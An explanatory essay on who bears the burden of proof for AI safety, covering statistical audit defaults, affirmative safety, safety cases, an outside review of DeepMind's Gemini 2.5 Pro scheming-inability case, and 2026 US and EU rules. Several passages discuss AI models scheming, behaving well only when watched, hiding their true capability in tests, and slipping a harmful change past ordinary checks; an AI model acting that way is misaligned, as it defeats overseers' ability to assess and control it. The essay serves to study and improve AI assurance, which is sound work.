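AI developers have no mathematical proof that their systems are safe, so someone has to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Either the developer may release the system unless someone shows that it is unsafe, or the developer must show that it is safe before releasing it.

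### Two defaults for the same data

Statisticians assign the burden of proof when they pick a null hypothesis, the statement they treat as true until the data make it implausible. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 1%, and an auditor runs 100 representative trials and sees no failures.

If the auditor assumes by default that the system is compliant, they ask whether this result would be surprising from a system that meets the limit. It wouldn't be, so the auditor keeps that assumption and the developer can announce a pass.

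If the default is "not compliant", she asks whether the result would be surprising from a system that fails slightly more than 1% of the time. Such a system has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so the result isn't surprising here either. The default stands again, so this time the developer has not shown compliance. To overturn it at the usual 5% level, the developer would need 299 trials without a failure.

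The table gives the chance that an audit clears a bad system, which fails 5% of the time, and a good one, which fails 0.1% of the time. The limit on the failure rate is 1% throughout.

| Trials | Bad system, default "compliant" | Good system, default "compliant" | Bad system, default "not compliant" | Good system, default "not compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | Nearly 100% | 0% | 0% |
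| 100 | 26% | Nearly 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 0.7% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 99.6% |

If a safety guarantee stands until an audit refutes it, a developer with a bad system does best to hire an auditor who runs only ten trials. If the developer must instead show that the guarantee holds, ten trials are too few to do that, so the developer has a reason to pay for a thorough audit. Drug regulators follow the second rule. A company has to show that its new drug works, and a trial too small to show this is not enough for approval.

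With 300 trials, the second default holds back a quarter of the systems that are ten times better than the limit, because a single failure is enough to block them. Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. If releasing a system that violates its claim does H times as much harm as releasing a sound one does good, release makes sense only when the chance of a violation is below 1/(1 + H). This cutoff is about 9% for H = 10 and 0.1% for H = 1,000. In the earlier example, a pass from an audit with 80% power left a 4.8% chance of a violation, which is low enough for release if H = 10 but far too high if H = 1,000.

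Putting the burden on developers is also practical. They hold the weights, the training data and the records of what their models have done, so they can produce most of the evidence more easily than an outsider can.

### Affirmative safety

Under most company safety frameworks, developers test for dangerous capabilities and add protections when they find one. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, objected that such frameworks reverse the burden of proof, because development continues until someone finds a danger. As an alternative, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that a regulator name the risks and set an acceptable probability for each, and that the developer present evidence that it keeps every risk below its limit. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*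 (2025) makes a similar proposal and suggests it would encourage developers to release models in phases.

Wasil and colleagues offer purely illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. They take the idea of setting such limits from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

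Engineers calculate the nuclear figure from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies and a model of how those failures combine, since they can't run a reactor for 10,000 years to check it. AI developers can't check a limit of 1 in 100,000 by trial either, because by the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 trial deployments without a catastrophe. Unlike nuclear engineers, they also lack measured failure rates for the parts and a trusted model of how the parts combine.

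Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the developer built it, as well as about the company's information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. One of their proposed tests would give the developer 100 models that behave identically, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when there are signs that someone is watching. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive ones from their internals alone. Such a test measures how well the developer's own methods detect deception, which a report of good behaviour does not.

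### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British regulators introduced the idea for nuclear power in 1965, and it later spread to other industries, including aviation and cars. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer first describes the whole system and where it will run, then breaks the claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe into claims about specific outcomes, such as the weights leaving the company's servers. It then argues that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, individually or together.

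Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types. They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable:

| Argument | Claim | Main point left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Whether testers brought out its full abilities |
| Control | It could not do so under the developer's restrictions and monitoring | Whether the testers' attacks were as good as the best real ones |
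| Trustworthiness | It could, but it will not | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser says that it is safe | Whether the adviser is honest and competent |

Like a mathematical proof, a safety case sets out every step of its argument, so a critic can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and can dispute a specific premise. She can do neither with a rating of "low". But many premises of a safety case are uncertain claims about the world, unlike those of a privacy theorem, which are definitions and facts about an algorithm.

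Uncertainty about the premises adds up quickly. The inability argument that Clymer and colleagues outline has six. The red team must have identified the ways to cause harm, for instance, and the model must fail a set of safe stand-in tasks even after training on them. If each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the probability of catastrophe. To guarantee by this argument alone that the risk is below 0.1%, a developer would need an average doubt of less than 0.017% about each premise. (The true risk may be much lower than the doubt, because a false premise does not cause a catastrophe. It only means that the argument no longer rules one out.)

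Developers can partly close the gap with a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task, a small mistake in the testing matters less. This works well for weak models but badly for strong ones, which is why Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as strong evidence that will not scale to more capable models. They expect that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities.

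Interest in safety cases grew quickly, although Buhl, Sett and colleagues noted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that it was largely unclear what one for a frontier system would contain. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since referred to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and UK AISI has published several safety case sketches.

### An outside review of one safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of harmful scheming (pursuing hidden aims). The conclusion follows if two main premises are true. The first is that a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm this way. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, which DeepMind based on its own tests.

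*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by six people, who each worked on it about a day a week for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to examine, but found problems in both premises and in the claim.

The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

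The first premise depended on the idea that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues answered with counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

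Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike example meets it. The CrowdStrike failure was also an accident, and DeepMind could reply that a deliberate saboteur would have to hide her intentions. But it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, and a scheming model might need to get only one through. The reviewers found this weakness without running the model, much as privacy auditors found most false guarantees by reading.

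For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best. The reviewers declined to put numbers on these judgements because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

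None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. If the default is "not compliant", the review means that DeepMind's argument did not yet justify a release, whereas if the default is "compliant", the review changes nothing because it did not demonstrate any harm.

### How accountants word their opinions

Financial auditors use standard terms for different strengths of evidence. In a full audit they give reasonable assurance, which their international standards describe as high but not absolute. In a review, which is cheaper, they give limited assurance.

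| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Examining records, testing controls, confirming balances with banks | Mainly questioning managers and looking for odd figures |
| Form of the opinion | In our opinion, the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that they do not |

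The first opinion is a positive statement about the accounts, and the auditor needs enough evidence to support it. The second is a report that a search found nothing. Anthropic's statement that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" is of the second kind, as are most red teaming results. Readers can easily mistake such a statement for the first kind. The fixed wording used in accounting is meant to prevent that mistake.

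Accountants also have a rule for missing evidence. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify her opinion or state that she is not giving one. She may not give a clean opinion just because she found no errors in the records she was allowed to see.

Auditors plan a full audit using the same idea as statistical power. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the accounts contain a serious error, and wants at most a 5% chance that there is one and she misses it. Her tests then need at least a 90% chance of finding an error if there is one, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05. In practice auditors often set these figures by judgement, but to do the calculation they must consider how likely their tests are to find an error.

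Reasonable assurance can still be wrong. The German payments company Wirecard received clean audit opinions for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. AI auditors have a harder job than financial auditors, who have detailed rules for what accounts should contain and can ask a bank to confirm a balance. No outside party holds an independent record of how a model would behave in untested situations. AI auditors could honestly give limited assurance on many claims today. They could give reasonable assurance on some narrow ones, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, but hardly on the claim that catastrophic risk is low.

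Brundage and colleagues, whose assurance levels serve a similar purpose for AI audits, warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise if standards are not high.

### What current rules require

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page accord. Companies set up controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

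The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
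| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start a month before the companies must have standards to check against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their task is also unclear. The September text calls for an assessment of whether controls work, whereas the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes someone hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that every control works as designed without forming an opinion on whether the model is safe.

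The government has a separate framework for evaluating new models, which it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework is voluntary and that the White House would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell from it who has to show what.

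State law is binding but requires less auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state therefore has to show that a statement was false, which will be very difficult for a statement as vague as "the risk is low".

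New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, doesn't require an outside audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

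The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could pose systemic risk, and a developer who disagrees must argue that its model does not. This presumption determines which duties apply, not whether the model is safe. Developers of models in this category must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks.

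Under a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, developers that sign must decide before release whether the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria set in advance, and explain the decision to the EU's AI Office. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched and found nobody suitable. A developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must show that it complies with the law in some other adequate way.

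Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Is an outside audit required? | Of what? | To what standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | Whether internal controls work | The companies' own minimum standards |
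| SB 53 | No | – | The company's own framework, and no misleading statements |
| RAISE Act | No | – | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | No regular audit, but the Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model | Compliance and systemic risks | The duties in the Act |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions, for developers that sign | The model's systemic risks | Criteria the developer sets in advance |

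Affirmative safety would require a developer to prove to an outsider, before release, that risk is below a limit someone else has set, and none of these rules requires that. The EU code comes closest because it requires a reasoned decision in advance, but the developer chooses the limit and judges whether the risk is below it.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not specify who may do the outside assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. An assessor might have helped design the controls she is assessing, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on audit quality.

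Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits of this kind, and strict accreditation would probably help established firms like hers more than small research groups. Another professional auditor also calls for rules in a Federal News Network opinion article, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that careless auditors undercut careful ones. Both have a stake in whether such rules are adopted, but the gap they describe is real. It matters because, as the table of defaults shows, when "compliant" is the default, the weakest audit, which is usually also the cheapest, is the most likely to clear a bad system.

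Accreditation alone would not solve the problem, because a firm could meet every professional standard and still be unable to find a jailbreak. Desai acknowledges that assurance professionals know about controls and evidence while technical evaluators know about models and attacks, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

### Objections to a heavier burden

Critics of a heavy burden of proof can point out that no known method would meet it. Miotti and Wasil concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", and they accept that developers should therefore not build systems above a certain size until someone finds out how. For anyone who thinks the benefits of such systems are large, this amounts to a ban.

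A regulator could instead set a limit that developers can meet, and state openly how much risk that leaves. The missing method is just as much of a problem when outsiders bear the burden of proof. Neither they nor the developer can show whether the system is safe, and the release goes ahead without anyone having to admit that the question is open.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work. Writing a good case, or reviewing one with access to the model and the company's records, would take much more, but frontier developers can afford it. Desai worries that smaller firms might be unable to pay for expensive audits. California's law addresses this by applying its main duties only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

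Delay is a more serious problem. The DeepMind review lasted three months, and Anthropic's September and November releases were less than three months apart. If every model had to wait for such a review, its successor might be ready before the review was finished. Barrett and colleagues think closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing parts, but they leave open how short a full review could be.

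One review could also cover several models, if the first is far enough below the danger level. DeepMind already assumes that if a model does not reach the alert threshold for a critical capability level, no model developed before the next scheduled test will reach that level. Barrett and colleagues object that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so developers are working to increase the same abilities they describe as missing in the safety case. They want developers to state in each safety case which observations would invalidate it.

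The last objection is that developers would produce paperwork instead of safety. A well-known British example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had treated 30 years of flying without a disaster as proof that the Nimrod was safe, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

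Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see a risk of such "paper safety" in AI. They object that AI safety cases are mostly written after a model is finished and argue that tests have found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that testing is only one part of the safety argument. They want developers to start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. Ryan Greenblatt, whom they cite, worries that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' thinking and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

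Clymer and colleagues propose countering biased arguments by paying independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The regulator would then hear both sides, as in a trial. Privacy research has a similar division of labour, where the people who write the proof are rarely the ones who break the code. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But Haddon-Cave had proposed them as a replacement for safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using the two together.
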